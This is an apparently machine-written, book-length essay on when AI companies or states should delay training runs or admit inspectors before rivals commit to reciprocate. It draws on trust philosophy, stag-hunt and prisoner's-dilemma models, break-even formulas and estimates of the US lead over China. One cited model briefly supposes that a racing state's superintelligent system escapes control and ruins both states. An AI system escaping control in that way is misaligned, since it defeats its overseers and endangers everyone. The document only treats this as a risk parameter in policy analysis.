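# Relying on partners' future AI safety cooperation before they have committed to it

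## What it means to rely on a partner that has not committed

The companies and governments that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems compete with one another, and many measures that would make those systems safer take time or require revealing secrets. A developer that slows down to test its models gives its rivals a chance to catch up. If the rivals slowed down as well, it would lose less ground and the safety benefit would be greater, so each developer has reason to ask what the others will do. Often they have signed no agreement that settles this. A company or government then has to decide whether to take a safety step now, expecting that someone else will do its share later.

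Suppose developer A can delay its next training run, the long computation that produces a new model, by six weeks for safety tests. If only A delays, it would achieve little, because developer B would release a comparable system anyway, and A would lose six weeks of its lead (the time B would need to reach A's present capability). If B later delays a run of its own for about as long, both get time for testing and A keeps its lead. B has said that it likes the idea but has not committed to a delay.

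Here A is the first mover and B is the partner, which may be a rival or an ally. A relies on B when it takes a step, such as delaying, that is worthwhile only if B later cooperates. Some delays involve no reliance. If A has found a fault in its model and would want the six weeks even if B raced ahead, B's plans hardly matter.

Two states can face the same choice. State A could admit foreign inspectors to its largest data centres in the hope that state B will open its own, even though B's foreign minister has only called the proposal interesting. A company that misjudges its rival loses six weeks, but if A misjudges B, it cannot take back what the inspectors have seen.

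### Reliance and trust

Many philosophers distinguish trusting a partner from relying on it, and the difference affects what A should look at before it decides. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) defines trust as reliance on another's good will, which leaves those who trust open to betrayal. People can also rely on someone without believing in their good will. In Baier's example, customers may have no choice but to keep buying from a shop where someone has poisoned the food. They can still count on the shopkeeper's concern for profit, or on the poisoner's fear of a new security guard. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, would have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down.

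In 1994, Richard Holton distinguished reliance from trust. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains his view, a person relies on something by planning on the supposition that it will happen, even if they doubt it will. Trusting someone also involves regarding them as a responsible agent and being ready to feel betrayed by them.

Katherine Hawley's 2014 account of trust fits A's position most closely. She defines trusting someone to do something as believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it (quoted in full in Tallant 2022, *Trusting What Ought to Happen*). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* repeats her example of a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch and whose leftovers you eat. You rely on the colleague, but you have no complaint if one day there are no leftovers. If the two of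 you had discussed tomorrow's lunch and looked forward to it together, you might fairly expect an apology. In another of Hawley's examples, two armed strangers meet in a lawless desert. Each may predict, however confidently, whether the other will shoot, but she thinks both trust and distrust are out of place because neither has promised anything.

B is in roughly the stranger's position. If B never delays a run, A may regret its own delay but cannot accuse B of breaking a promise. B's record of keeping promises is also less useful to A than it might seem, because B has not made one here. A needs to forecast what B will do from B's interests, habits and means.

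Hawley uses "commitment" broadly, to include implicit undertakings and those that come with a role. Months of joint planning between A and B might therefore create a commitment even if neither signs anything. The following chapters use the word more narrowly, to mean an undertaking that law, contract, reputation or physical limits make hard to break.

Tallant disputes Hawley's account. He holds that to trust someone is to believe that they ought to do something and that they would do it if called upon. On this view, a traveller who lowers his gun because he thinks people in the desert should not shoot each other does trust the stranger, however unwisely. A's managers could make the same mistake if they are convinced that any responsible company ought to slow down and come to treat B as though it had agreed to. Hawley also doubted that trust can apply to groups at all. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting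 groups*, replies that organisations can hold commitments and act on them, so the distinction applies to them too. A does not have to settle that dispute, since one can rely on a company or a state either way.

### From silence to commitment

Several positions lie between saying nothing and signing a contract, and negotiators often confuse them. The table shows what each would look like in B's case.

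| Position | What B has done | What it would cost B to go back on it |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Left A's proposal unanswered | Nothing |
| Expressed sympathy | Told reporters that slower development would be good for everyone | Nothing, or next to it |
| Conditional statement | Announced that it will delay a run by six weeks if A does so first | Nothing until A has delayed, then some embarrassment |
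| Voluntary pledge | Published a promise to delay its next run, whatever A does | Some reputation, but no legal penalty |
| Binding commitment | Signed a contract under which it forfeits a large deposit if the run starts early | The deposit |

Partners that have not committed often express sympathy for cooperation. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called pacing (deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up) "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A can learn something from such a remark about what B is willing to say publicly, but the remark doesn't give B any new reason to act.

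A conditional statement can give A much more to rely on if B words the condition precisely. There would be little dispute about whether A had met the condition "if A delays its next run by six weeks", whereas B could decide afterwards that A had never met "if others act responsibly". On Hawley's account, A could properly trust B once A had met a clear condition, because B would then have a commitment to live up to.

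Whether a pledge counts as a commitment depends on how much the partner would lose by breaking it. A company whose customers would leave if it broke a public promise may keep that promise more reliably than it would keep a contract with a trivial fine. The promise then counts as a commitment, even though no court would enforce it.

### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

How much A can infer from B's friendly statements depends on what B wants. One of game theorists' two standard pictures of this problem comes from a story by Rousseau, which *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) treats as a prototype of the social contract. Hunters can catch a deer only if every man keeps to his post, and a hare runs past one of them. In the game based on this story, each hunter does best by cooperating if he expects the others to cooperate, and by chasing a hare if he expects them to chase hares. The group can therefore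 settle into either pattern, and nobody gains by breaking from it alone.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not cooperating (defecting), whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. *Evolution and the Social Contract* (Skyrms 2009) gives payoffs in which a player earns 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating if the other cooperates, and 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating if the other defects. The better choice therefore does not depend on what a player expects the other to do, and even a player who is certain that the other will cooperate does better by defecting.

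Small changes in circumstances turn one game into another. Skyrms describes two men in a rowing boat with a hot dinner waiting across the lake. If they sit one behind the other, each with a full set of oars, each wants to row whether or not the other does. If they sit side by side with one oar apiece, a lone rower only turns the boat in circles, which makes it a stag hunt. If each has a full set of oars again but no dinner is waiting, each may prefer to rest while the other rows.

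The AI race has the same ambiguity. Axios calls it "the classic prisoner's dilemma", while Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call a race between states to build superintelligence a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. They start from the premises of those who favour racing, namely that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that states are informed and care most about survival. They infer from these premises that racing invites attack by a frightened rival, raises the risk of losing control of the system and concentrates power inside the winning country. A state that understood this would race only if it believed others would. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches the same ranking of outcomes. Katzke and Futerman's argument shows how governments that hold those premises should rank the outcomes, but a government that sees AI mainly as a source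 of economic growth may not hold them.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. F is the value of arriving first, S is the value of arriving second, and *x* is the chance (below one half) that a country keeping to the baseline still arrives first against one that accelerates. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* from the added danger. A country that accelerates while the other holds back gains (0.5 − *x*)(F − S) in expected value from the race but loses *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when this gain exceeds *c*, and a coordination game with the structure of a stag hunt when *c* is larger.

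To illustrate how a change in the shared danger reorders the outcomes, suppose F is 10, S is 2 and *x* is one quarter, so that the gain from accelerating alone is 2.

| Outcome for one country | Danger *c* = 1 | Danger *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates, the other holds back | 7 | 4 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 2 |
| It holds back, the other accelerates | 3 | 0 |

With the smaller danger, a country does better by accelerating, whatever the other country chooses. With the larger danger, it should hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too. The confidence it needs (the break-even probability) depends on the sizes of the payoffs. The only difference in the technology between the columns is how dangerous haste is, so much of the disagreement over which game describes AI is about risk.

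In the RAND model, both countries see that risk the same way. Real partners may disagree, so A can face a stag hunt while B faces a prisoner's dilemma. This is the dangerous combination if A moves first, because A cannot infer B's willingness to cooperate from its own.

How far ahead a partner plans also matters. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development earns a player more in every round, and two unsafe players earn 2 each per round while two safe players earn 1 each. Mutual safety becomes better for both players only over the whole race, once the accumulated risk from unsafe play can exceed about 13 percent. A company that plans one quarter at a time might see no dilemma in such a race and conclude that it should go faster.

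### What cheap talk can do

B's friendly remark is cheap talk, a statement that the speaker can make without losing anything, whether or not it is true. In a prisoner's dilemma, A should give it almost no weight. B does better by racing whatever A does, and gains further if A slows down, so B has reason to sound encouraging even if it doesn't intend to delay.

Talk looks more useful in a stag hunt, because B would want to keep its word if it believed that A would too. The game theorist Robert Aumann saw a problem even here, using a variant in which two stag hunters get 9 each and two hare hunters get 7 each, but if one hunts each animal, the hare hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. A hare hunter therefore does better if the other player hunts stag, so each player will say "stag" whatever they plan to do. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag conveys no information. *Self-Serving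 Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) recounts that the economists Farrell and Rabin still expected talk to work. They also read the evidence as suggesting that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them.

Aumann's difficulty applies to AI. In the right-hand column of the table above, a country that accelerates gets 4 if the other holds back and 2 if the other does not. A developer that means to race therefore wants its rival to slow down, so B would tell A "we like the idea" whether or not it was sincere.

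Talk can still help sincere parties recognize each other. A stag hunt can fail between two willing hunters if each doubts that the other knows he is willing. Open statements help create common knowledge, in which each side knows the other's view and knows that the other knows its own. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by AI company employees. Abraham and colleagues think common knowledge has to come with verification, a way for one party to check that another is doing what it said.

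### Three ways the partner can fail

Suppose A delays and B does not follow. B may not want to cooperate. Perhaps it never did, or perhaps A's delay made racing more attractive by giving B a chance to take the lead. The prisoner's dilemma describes this failure, and only a change in B's incentives would fix it.

B may also be willing to cooperate but unable to. Its investors might refuse, or its government might order it to continue. Tallant gives an everyday example. Elizabeth orders food for an important dinner, then learns that the caterers are sincere but incompetent, so she no longer believes the food will arrive on time. Similarly, a sincere head of government may lack the votes for the inspection law that A is counting on. A would have to ask who in B's organisation can stop a training run and whether that person has agreed, because better evidence of B's good intentions would not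 show that B is able to cooperate.

B may also cooperate too late, delaying a run six months after A did, by which time it has already trained the system that A hoped both would test more carefully. B's pause may even restore A's lead, but it cannot provide the testing time that A wanted.

A may be unable to tell these failures apart for months, because a partner that is still persuading its board and one that has privately decided to race both keep saying they like the idea. A should respond to the first with patience and help, but to the second by resuming its training run.

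### Why not wait for a commitment

A should get B's signature first if it can, but sometimes there isn't time before A's training run is due to start. Contracts and treaties take time to negotiate, and a treaty may then need a legislature's approval. If A hasn't decided by the start date, it has in effect chosen not to delay. Some commitments are also impossible for now because nobody has built the means of checking them. *Pacing the Frontier* states that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace development deliberately.

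Waiting for a partner to commit can also prevent cooperation that both sides want. In a stag hunt, two willing parties that each wait for the other to commit will both keep racing, and each will take the other's racing as evidence that it was right to wait.

Abraham and colleagues also add time pressure in a version of their model with many rounds. Each round carries some chance that one country builds the decisive system, which ends the game and makes later cooperation worthless. If that chance were 5 percent a month, an agreement that took a year to conclude would come too late about 46 percent of the time.

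A sceptic can accept all this and still start the run on schedule. A must decide by the deadline using the evidence it has, but the deadline does not make B more likely to follow, and a developer short of time may be tempted to read more into a friendly remark than B meant.

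## How sure of the partner the first mover needs to be

A can move first without being certain that B will follow, as long as it thinks B is likely enough to follow that the expected gain from B following outweighs the expected loss from B not following. The probability required depends on four payoffs, and A can work it out even from rough estimates of them.

### The break-even probability

The table shows what A gets in each case, with numbers chosen for illustration.

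| | B cooperates | B does not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| A acts first | *a* = 10 (both hold back) | *b* = −6 (only A holds back) |
| A does not act | *c* = 6 (only B holds back) | *d* = 2 (neither holds back) |

If *p* is the chance that B cooperates, A can expect *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* from acting first and *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d* from carrying on as before. Acting first is better when *p*(*a* − *c*) is greater than (1 − *p*)(*d* − *b*), which rearranges to:

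*p* > (*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*))

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. The difference *a* − *c* is what A gains by acting first if B cooperates, and *d* − *b* is what A loses by acting first if B does not. With the numbers in the table, A gains 4 or loses 8, so it should act first only if *p* is above 8/12, or 0.67. At even odds, A expects 2 from acting first and 4 from not doing so. At 80 percent, it expects 6.8 from acting first and 5.2 from not doing so.

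How sure A needs to be depends only on the ratio of the loss to the gain. If the loss is twice the gain, A needs odds of two to one that its partner will cooperate. A government that thinks being overtaken would be a disaster might put *b* at −30, and would then need to be 89 percent sure that its partner will cooperate.

A also has to estimate *p* as the chance that B cooperates in time, which is lower than the chance that B wants to. Suppose A puts the chance that B is willing at 90 percent, the chance that a willing B is able at 90 percent, and the chance that it then acts soon enough at 80 percent. Multiplying these gives about 0.65, which is below the 0.67 A needs, even though each estimate is optimistic.

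The formula works only if *a* exceeds *c*. If *c* is larger, as in a prisoner's dilemma, no probability is high enough. *Against racing to AGI* uses payoffs of this kind to set out the view it opposes, with *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 2. Putting those numbers into the formula gives a break-even probability of 2, or 200 percent. Better evidence about B would be no use to someone with those payoffs, though an argument that racing is more dangerous than they think might be. (If *b* is at least as large as *d*, A should hold back whatever B does, so it is not relying on B.)

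The paper also warns readers not to rely much on its payoff numbers beyond their order. The order is enough to tell a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma, but a break-even probability depends on the sizes of the gaps between payoffs, and nobody can measure those precisely in an AI race.

In the RAND model from the previous chapter, the break-even probability that the partner will cooperate is the expected gain from accelerating alone divided by the added danger from haste. With a gain of 2, the first mover needs to be 50 percent confident in the partner if the danger is 4, but only 25 percent confident if it is 8. If the danger is 2 or less, even certainty is not enough. Two advisers who agree on how likely the partner is to cooperate can therefore disagree about whether to rely on it because they estimate the danger differently.

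### Limiting the loss, and risk dominance

A often has more control over *b* than over B. If A can arrange for acting alone to leave it with −1 instead of −6, the possible loss falls from 8 to 3, and the break-even probability falls from 0.67 to 3/7, or 0.43. If the loss builds up evenly over a six-week delay, A could achieve this by resuming its training run after about 16 days. It would have to know by then that B was not going to follow, so the choice of review dates matters.

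This change also takes the break-even probability below one half, which makes holding back the risk-dominant choice. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced risk dominance in 1988 to help predict which of two stable outcomes players will reach. In a game where both players have the same payoffs, the risk-dominant choice is the one with the higher expected payoff if the other player is equally likely to do either thing. With *b* at −6, carrying on is risk dominant (4 against 2), although both players would be far better off if both held back. With *b* at −1, holding back is risk dominant (4.5 against 4).

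Aumann's version of the stag hunt is an extreme case. A hunter who goes after the stag gains 1 if the other does the same and loses 7 if not, so he should do it only if he is at least 87.5 percent sure that the other will too. Only very convincing talk would make him that sure.

Risk dominance also matters because A and B do not see each other's payoffs exactly. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that small errors in how players see payoffs can push two rational players towards the risk-dominant choice, even if both would prefer the other outcome. A may be willing to hold back but still wonder whether B sees slightly worse payoffs, and whether B is wondering the same about A. Their result suggests that A and B should both try to reduce what either would lose by acting alone, since protecting only A would leave B with its doubts.

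### How much of a slowdown the lead can cover

In an AI race, *b* depends largely on the first mover's lead. Suppose A is seven months ahead and B continues at full speed. A six-week delay leaves A about five and a half months ahead, while an eight-month delay puts it behind. If A instead slowed to 80 percent of its normal speed, its lead would last 35 months, and at half speed it would last 14. A may lose little by acting alone while it stays in front, but much more once B overtakes it.

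Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied this reasoning to countries in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating among democracies, and then globally. He wrote that pacing within democracies would be "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes" (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). He argued that if democracies slowed by more than that lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

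Under the formula, the United States could slow down within its lead without being very sure that China would cooperate, because it would still be ahead if China raced on. It would need far more confidence to slow down beyond that. That is why Amodei also wants to enlarge the lead. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* (2026) lists the measures he asked for, which include withholding advanced chips from China, cracking down on chip smuggling and preventing unauthorized distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's model).

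David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, gives a similar estimate of the United States' lead but disagrees with Amodei that the country can give up some of it. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". Amodei puts the lead at rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

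Companies have smaller leads to give up than countries do. Amodei said the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and called Anthropic's own six-week delay "very substantial" for that reason. A slowdown that uses up a fraction of the United States' lead over China could erase one American company's whole lead over another.

It is also unclear how large a lead would be enough. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she put this question to people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down, and none had a clear answer. She thinks their implicit answer is "the larger, the better", and that it comes more from anxiety about China than from measurements. If officials treat any narrowing of the gap as a defeat, *b* will look intolerable to them however far ahead they are.

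### Whether the follower would slow down too

Amodei's limit assumes that China would continue at full speed. *America First*, an online essay, points out that this assumption is hard to reconcile with another common claim, that Chinese developers progress by copying US models. If they do, slowing US development might slow both countries without a treaty. The essay calls this idea speculation and offers little evidence for it, but others have tried to estimate the effect.

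ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from work by the think tank IFP. The top US developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates, from scarce evidence, that distillation lets Chinese developers make up about half of that lead. ChinaTalk thinks they also benefit from following closely in other ways, such as by waiting a few months to buy the same training data for much less.

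Suppose distillation and similar methods move China forward by six months, and US developers hold each new model back for an extra six months. Chinese developers would lose about six months of newer models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power to reduce the US lead, though probably not eliminate it.

The reply is therefore strongest for delays in releasing models. ChinaTalk itself does not count these delays as pacing, because developers would keep improving their models in private. A country that slowed its actual progress would benefit less from this effect.

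American officials also cannot fully count on both a longer lead over China and China slowing when the US does. ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic reported early evidence that its new defences had cut the data taken by distillers by 90 to 99 percent. If that lasts, China may fall further behind, towards the lag of 13 or 14 months that ChinaTalk estimates it would have if it could not follow US models. But a US slowdown would then do less to slow China, because China would be copying less from US models.

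Dependence on chips limits how fast China can go alone, but it does not make China slow down when the United States does. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that tighter chip controls and less distillation could secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the developers it wants to restrict, so readers may want to check its case against other work. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, reaches a similar view of chips and puts the US advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one. He estimates that a leading US developer could do research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese counterpart of equal capability.

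If Parrack is right, the United States could regain some of what it lost by slowing down, which makes *b* less severe. This depends on the chip controls holding. It also depends on China not having already used its time in the lead to build a decisive system, since extra computing power would then help little. Parrack adds that the present lead is close to illusory if China can steal the models, so spending time on security may protect more of the lead than it loses.

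### How large the lead is

Published estimates of the US lead over China in AI range from nothing to more than a year. Epoch AI, a research group, compares when models from each country reached the same level on an index of many benchmarks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The UK AI Security Institute compared publicly downloadable Chinese models with closed US ones, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* (2026).

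Others concluded in 2026 that America's lead had gone. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence comparison of benchmark scores. But by late November, Tom's Hardware expected the gap to widen again, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

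| Estimate | Period | US lead |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Fedasiuk, in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce | After Kimi K3's release | None, or a couple of weeks in the headline |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in Mint | October 2026 | 3 percent on benchmark scores |
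| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Up to 9 months, from 3 to 6 before |

Much of the disagreement about the gap between US and Chinese models comes from measuring it in different units. Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with the best US model 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026, according to Business Today (2026). CAISI found an eight-month gap in April. Both can be right, because gaining a few points near the top of a test may take months. The gap also depends on the skill tested. The Decoder reports from CAISI's data that Chinese models have consistently trailed US ones on cybersecurity tasks since early 2025. ChinaTalk would add about two months to estimates based on release dates, because US developers often keep their best models private for longer.

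Most of these figures also measure something slightly different from what A needs to know. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Researchers usually report the first because they can measure it, but A needs a forecast of the second. A follower short of chips might take ten months to make the progress that took the leader seven, while one that can copy the leader's methods might take four.

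This uncertainty matters because a six-month slowdown fits within a nine-month lead but not a four-month one. A should average over the possibilities rather than rely on its preferred estimate. If it thinks *b* is equally likely to be −1 or −6, its expected *b* is −3.5 and it needs to be 58 percent sure that B will cooperate.

### Paying before there is a contract

So far we have assumed that B either cooperates or doesn't. But B may want an agreement and still hold out for better terms once A has done its share, which economists call hold-up.

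Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave an example in 1978 in which the owner of a printing press needs $5,500 a day from a publisher to cover all costs, including the cost of the press. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the owner has installed the press, the publisher can cut its offer to just above $3,500, and the owner will still do better to accept. Oliver Williamson described the general pattern, in which a buyer and a seller may each have plenty of alternatives before they deal with each other, but lose them once one has invested in something that is worth much less to anybody else.

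Two states negotiating over inspections could run into the same problem. Suppose each would gain 10 from an agreement, but A must first spend 8 refitting its data centres, and the refit is useless unless B joins. If they agree before A spends anything, their joint gain is 12. An equal split gives each of them 6, so B makes concessions worth 4 to cover half of A's cost. If A refits first, it has lost the 8 whether or not they agree, so they bargain over the full 20. An equal split then gives each of them 10, so B concedes nothing and A is left with 2 after the cost of the refit.

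If the refit cost 12, A would lose 2 by going first, although the two states together would still gain 8. A government that expected this loss would not refit. Oliver Hart and John Moore analysed this kind of underinvestment in papers from 1988 and 1990. When parties cannot write a contract that covers everything in advance, they expect to renegotiate later, and each invests too little because the other will get part of the benefit.

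*Precontractual Reliance* (2001), by Lucian Bebchuk and Omri Ben-Shahar, finds that negotiating parties spend too little before a deal if nobody has to compensate a disappointed partner, and too much if a party must always cover everything the other has spent. AI rivals with no agreement usually owe each other no compensation, so this work gives some reason to expect too little safety work in advance, even among those who would benefit from it.

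A delay can weaken A more than an idle press weakens its owner, because A's lost weeks let B catch up, while the owner's wasted money doesn't make the publisher any stronger. B then has less to fear from a race and can ask for more in return for avoiding one, perhaps a shorter delay of its own or fewer inspections.

A should include this in its payoffs. If B's harder bargaining would reduce *a* from 10 to 8, the original break-even probability rises from 0.67 to 0.8. Even with the loss limited to *b* = −1, the break-even probability rises from 0.43 to 0.6. If *a* falls to 6, A would do no better by acting first even if it were certain that B would follow.

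Hold-up matters most for steps that A cannot reverse and that have little value without B. If A spends its six weeks fixing faults in its own model, it keeps the benefit whatever B demands. If B asks for too much, A can threaten to end a delay early, but it cannot take back what inspectors have already learned.

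## Whether the partner's own interests favour cooperation

Because B has promised nothing, B's interests may be the best evidence A has of how likely B is to cooperate. If B would do better by slowing down once A has, A can count on B to do so, much as a customer counts on a shopkeeper's wish to make money. Several economists and philosophers have modelled AI races to find out when this is so. Their answers differ, mainly because they make different assumptions about how much winning is worth and how bad a disaster would be.

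### When pacing pays

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would pace themselves without a government making them. Each company chooses its speed of development at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one, and their progress sets a safety threshold. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is an ongoing chance of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits, and this chance can grow as the leading company moves further above the threshold. The danger does not depend on the gap between the companies.

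A company's profits rise at rate α as its own capability grows and fall at a lower rate β as its rival's capability grows. If both companies race, they develop at full speed forever. If they pace, a leader near the threshold slows down or pauses until its rival has caught up, and then both advance only as fast as safety allows.

Suppose the two companies are level at the threshold and could both slow from full speed to *g*. Each would give up (1 − *g*)α of profit growth from its own progress but avoid (1 − *g*)β of damage from its rival's. Slowing down together therefore costs each of them (1 − *g*)(α − β), and is worthwhile if the danger of racing is at least that large. A leader that slows down while its rival races also gives up (1 − *g*)α, but its rival's progress does as much damage as before, so slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the danger is greater than (1 − *g*)α.

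These two cutoffs divide the possible races into three regions, which the table shows for α = 2 and β = 1, with the danger expressed as a rate of disaster. An outcome is stable if neither company could gain by changing only its own plan.

| Stable outcomes | Danger if safety moves at half speed | Danger if safety moves at nine-tenths speed |
|---|---|---|
| Only racing | Below 0.5 | Below 0.1 |
| Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
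| Only pacing | Above 1 | Above 0.2 |

In the top row, cooperation is against B's interests, and A cannot change that by setting an example. In the bottom row, B's interests favour cooperation, so A can rely on them, and if A is ahead it would gain by slowing down for a while even if B raced. In the middle row, B will do whatever it expects A to do, whether that is pacing or racing.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example from this middle region, with safety moving at half speed and a danger of 0.9. A leader with a small lead is at the threshold and considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival will race whatever happens, the leader gets 0.340 for each unit of its current profits by slowing down and 0.345 by racing throughout. If the rival would pace once the two were level, the leader would get about 0.370 by slowing down, according to Fudenberg and Koh's formulas. By the break-even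 calculation from the previous chapter, the leader should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 17 percent chance that the rival will pace.

The leader needs so little confidence because it risks very little. It slows down only until its rival catches up, sees at once what the rival does next, and can go back to racing. A company that had to slow down for longer, or could not see its rival's progress, would need more confidence.

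Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because companies give up less speed to match it. Greater danger also helps, as does patience if the danger grows during the race, because patient companies care more about the later years. If the danger above the threshold is constant, a larger β lowers the first cutoff but does not change the second. Companies that harm each other more by advancing therefore have more to gain from slowing down together, but no more reason to slow down alone.

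However, faster safety progress does not always get rid of the racing outcome. When the danger rises steadily with distance from the threshold, racing and pacing can both remain stable even if safety moves almost as fast as full-speed development. If capability is already far above the threshold, the leader will keep racing even when pacing would have been stable from a safer start, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth while the danger continued.

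All of this depends on a disaster destroying B's own profits. Fudenberg and Koh leave out any other harm, but note that companies would find pacing easier to sustain if they also cared about harm to society.

### What B can hide

Developers often use new AI systems internally before releasing them, so rivals learn of their progress late. Fudenberg and Koh model this delay as a fixed lag. A company that secretly goes back to full speed can then build a lead before its rival notices. If companies prioritising safety develop at half speed and the lag is six months, the lead is worth three months of full-speed development. The rival can start racing once it finds out, but the company that cheated keeps its head start.

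In the middle region, pacing therefore lasts only if the lag is short enough. With the half-speed numbers above and a constant danger of 0.9, the formulas give a maximum lag of about 0.61 units of time. At a danger of 0.6, the maximum is about 0.09, so reducing the danger by a third makes the maximum lag about seven times shorter. If the danger is high enough, pacing can last with any lag, and if it is too low, pacing fails however short the lag is.

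A company can therefore gain by committing to show its rival what it is doing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators follow the company's internal work. If B refuses any such arrangement, A should be less willing to rely on B, even if B would like both companies to pace.

Faster news can also make cooperation harder. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each company suspects that its rival is a type that never stops racing. Stopping is permanent, and a company learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. In the paper's numerical example, each company gets 10 if both stop at once, about 1.2 if both race forever, and about 0.7 if it stops and its rival never does.

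With an average delay of two units of time, both companies race until disaster if each thinks there is less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. Above about 17 percent, it pays to stop first if the rival would otherwise keep racing. In between, two willing companies may stop at the same moment or may never stop, because neither wants to go first. (These percentages are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing.)

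If the average delay falls to 1.25 units, the middle range narrows to between 11 and 13 percent. Stopping first becomes less risky because a willing rival will follow sooner. But a company also loses less by racing until its rival has stopped, and the temptation to do so can ruin a plan to stop together. Two companies that are each 10 percent sure of the other could stop together with the longer delay, but not with the shorter one. Better monitoring therefore helps A most if A is prepared to move first.

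### Why other models give different answers

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a gloomier model in 2016, in which developers choose once how much safety to give up for speed. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains how this can become a race to the bottom. A developer that spends less on safety improves its own chance of winning and worsens everyone else's, so the others have a reason to cut their spending too. The leading developers take more risks when the race between them is close, and more still when they are enemies, because each minds more about losing to the other.

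In Armstrong's model, a developer can lose no more from a disaster than it would have gained by winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes this one assumption and lets the loss be far larger. In its model, two states choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant work. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance that its system escapes control and ruins both states.

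They measure the cost of losing control against the value of winning safely. Their formulas give the following results if the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little technical uncertainty.

| Cost of losing control, if a safe win is worth 1 | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and otherwise races |
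| Above about 8.9 | Both pause |

As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, there is a wide middle range in which the outcome depends on expectations. If the loser kept 30 percent of the prize, the limits of this range would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A might therefore make B more willing to pause by promising to share the benefits if A won, as long as B believed the promise.

Roussel and colleagues also find a case that is especially bad for a first mover. A state that is clearly ahead may want to pause even if its rival races, because it has a good chance of winning anyway and fears a disaster. Its rival may then race harder because it sees the pause as a rare chance to overtake.

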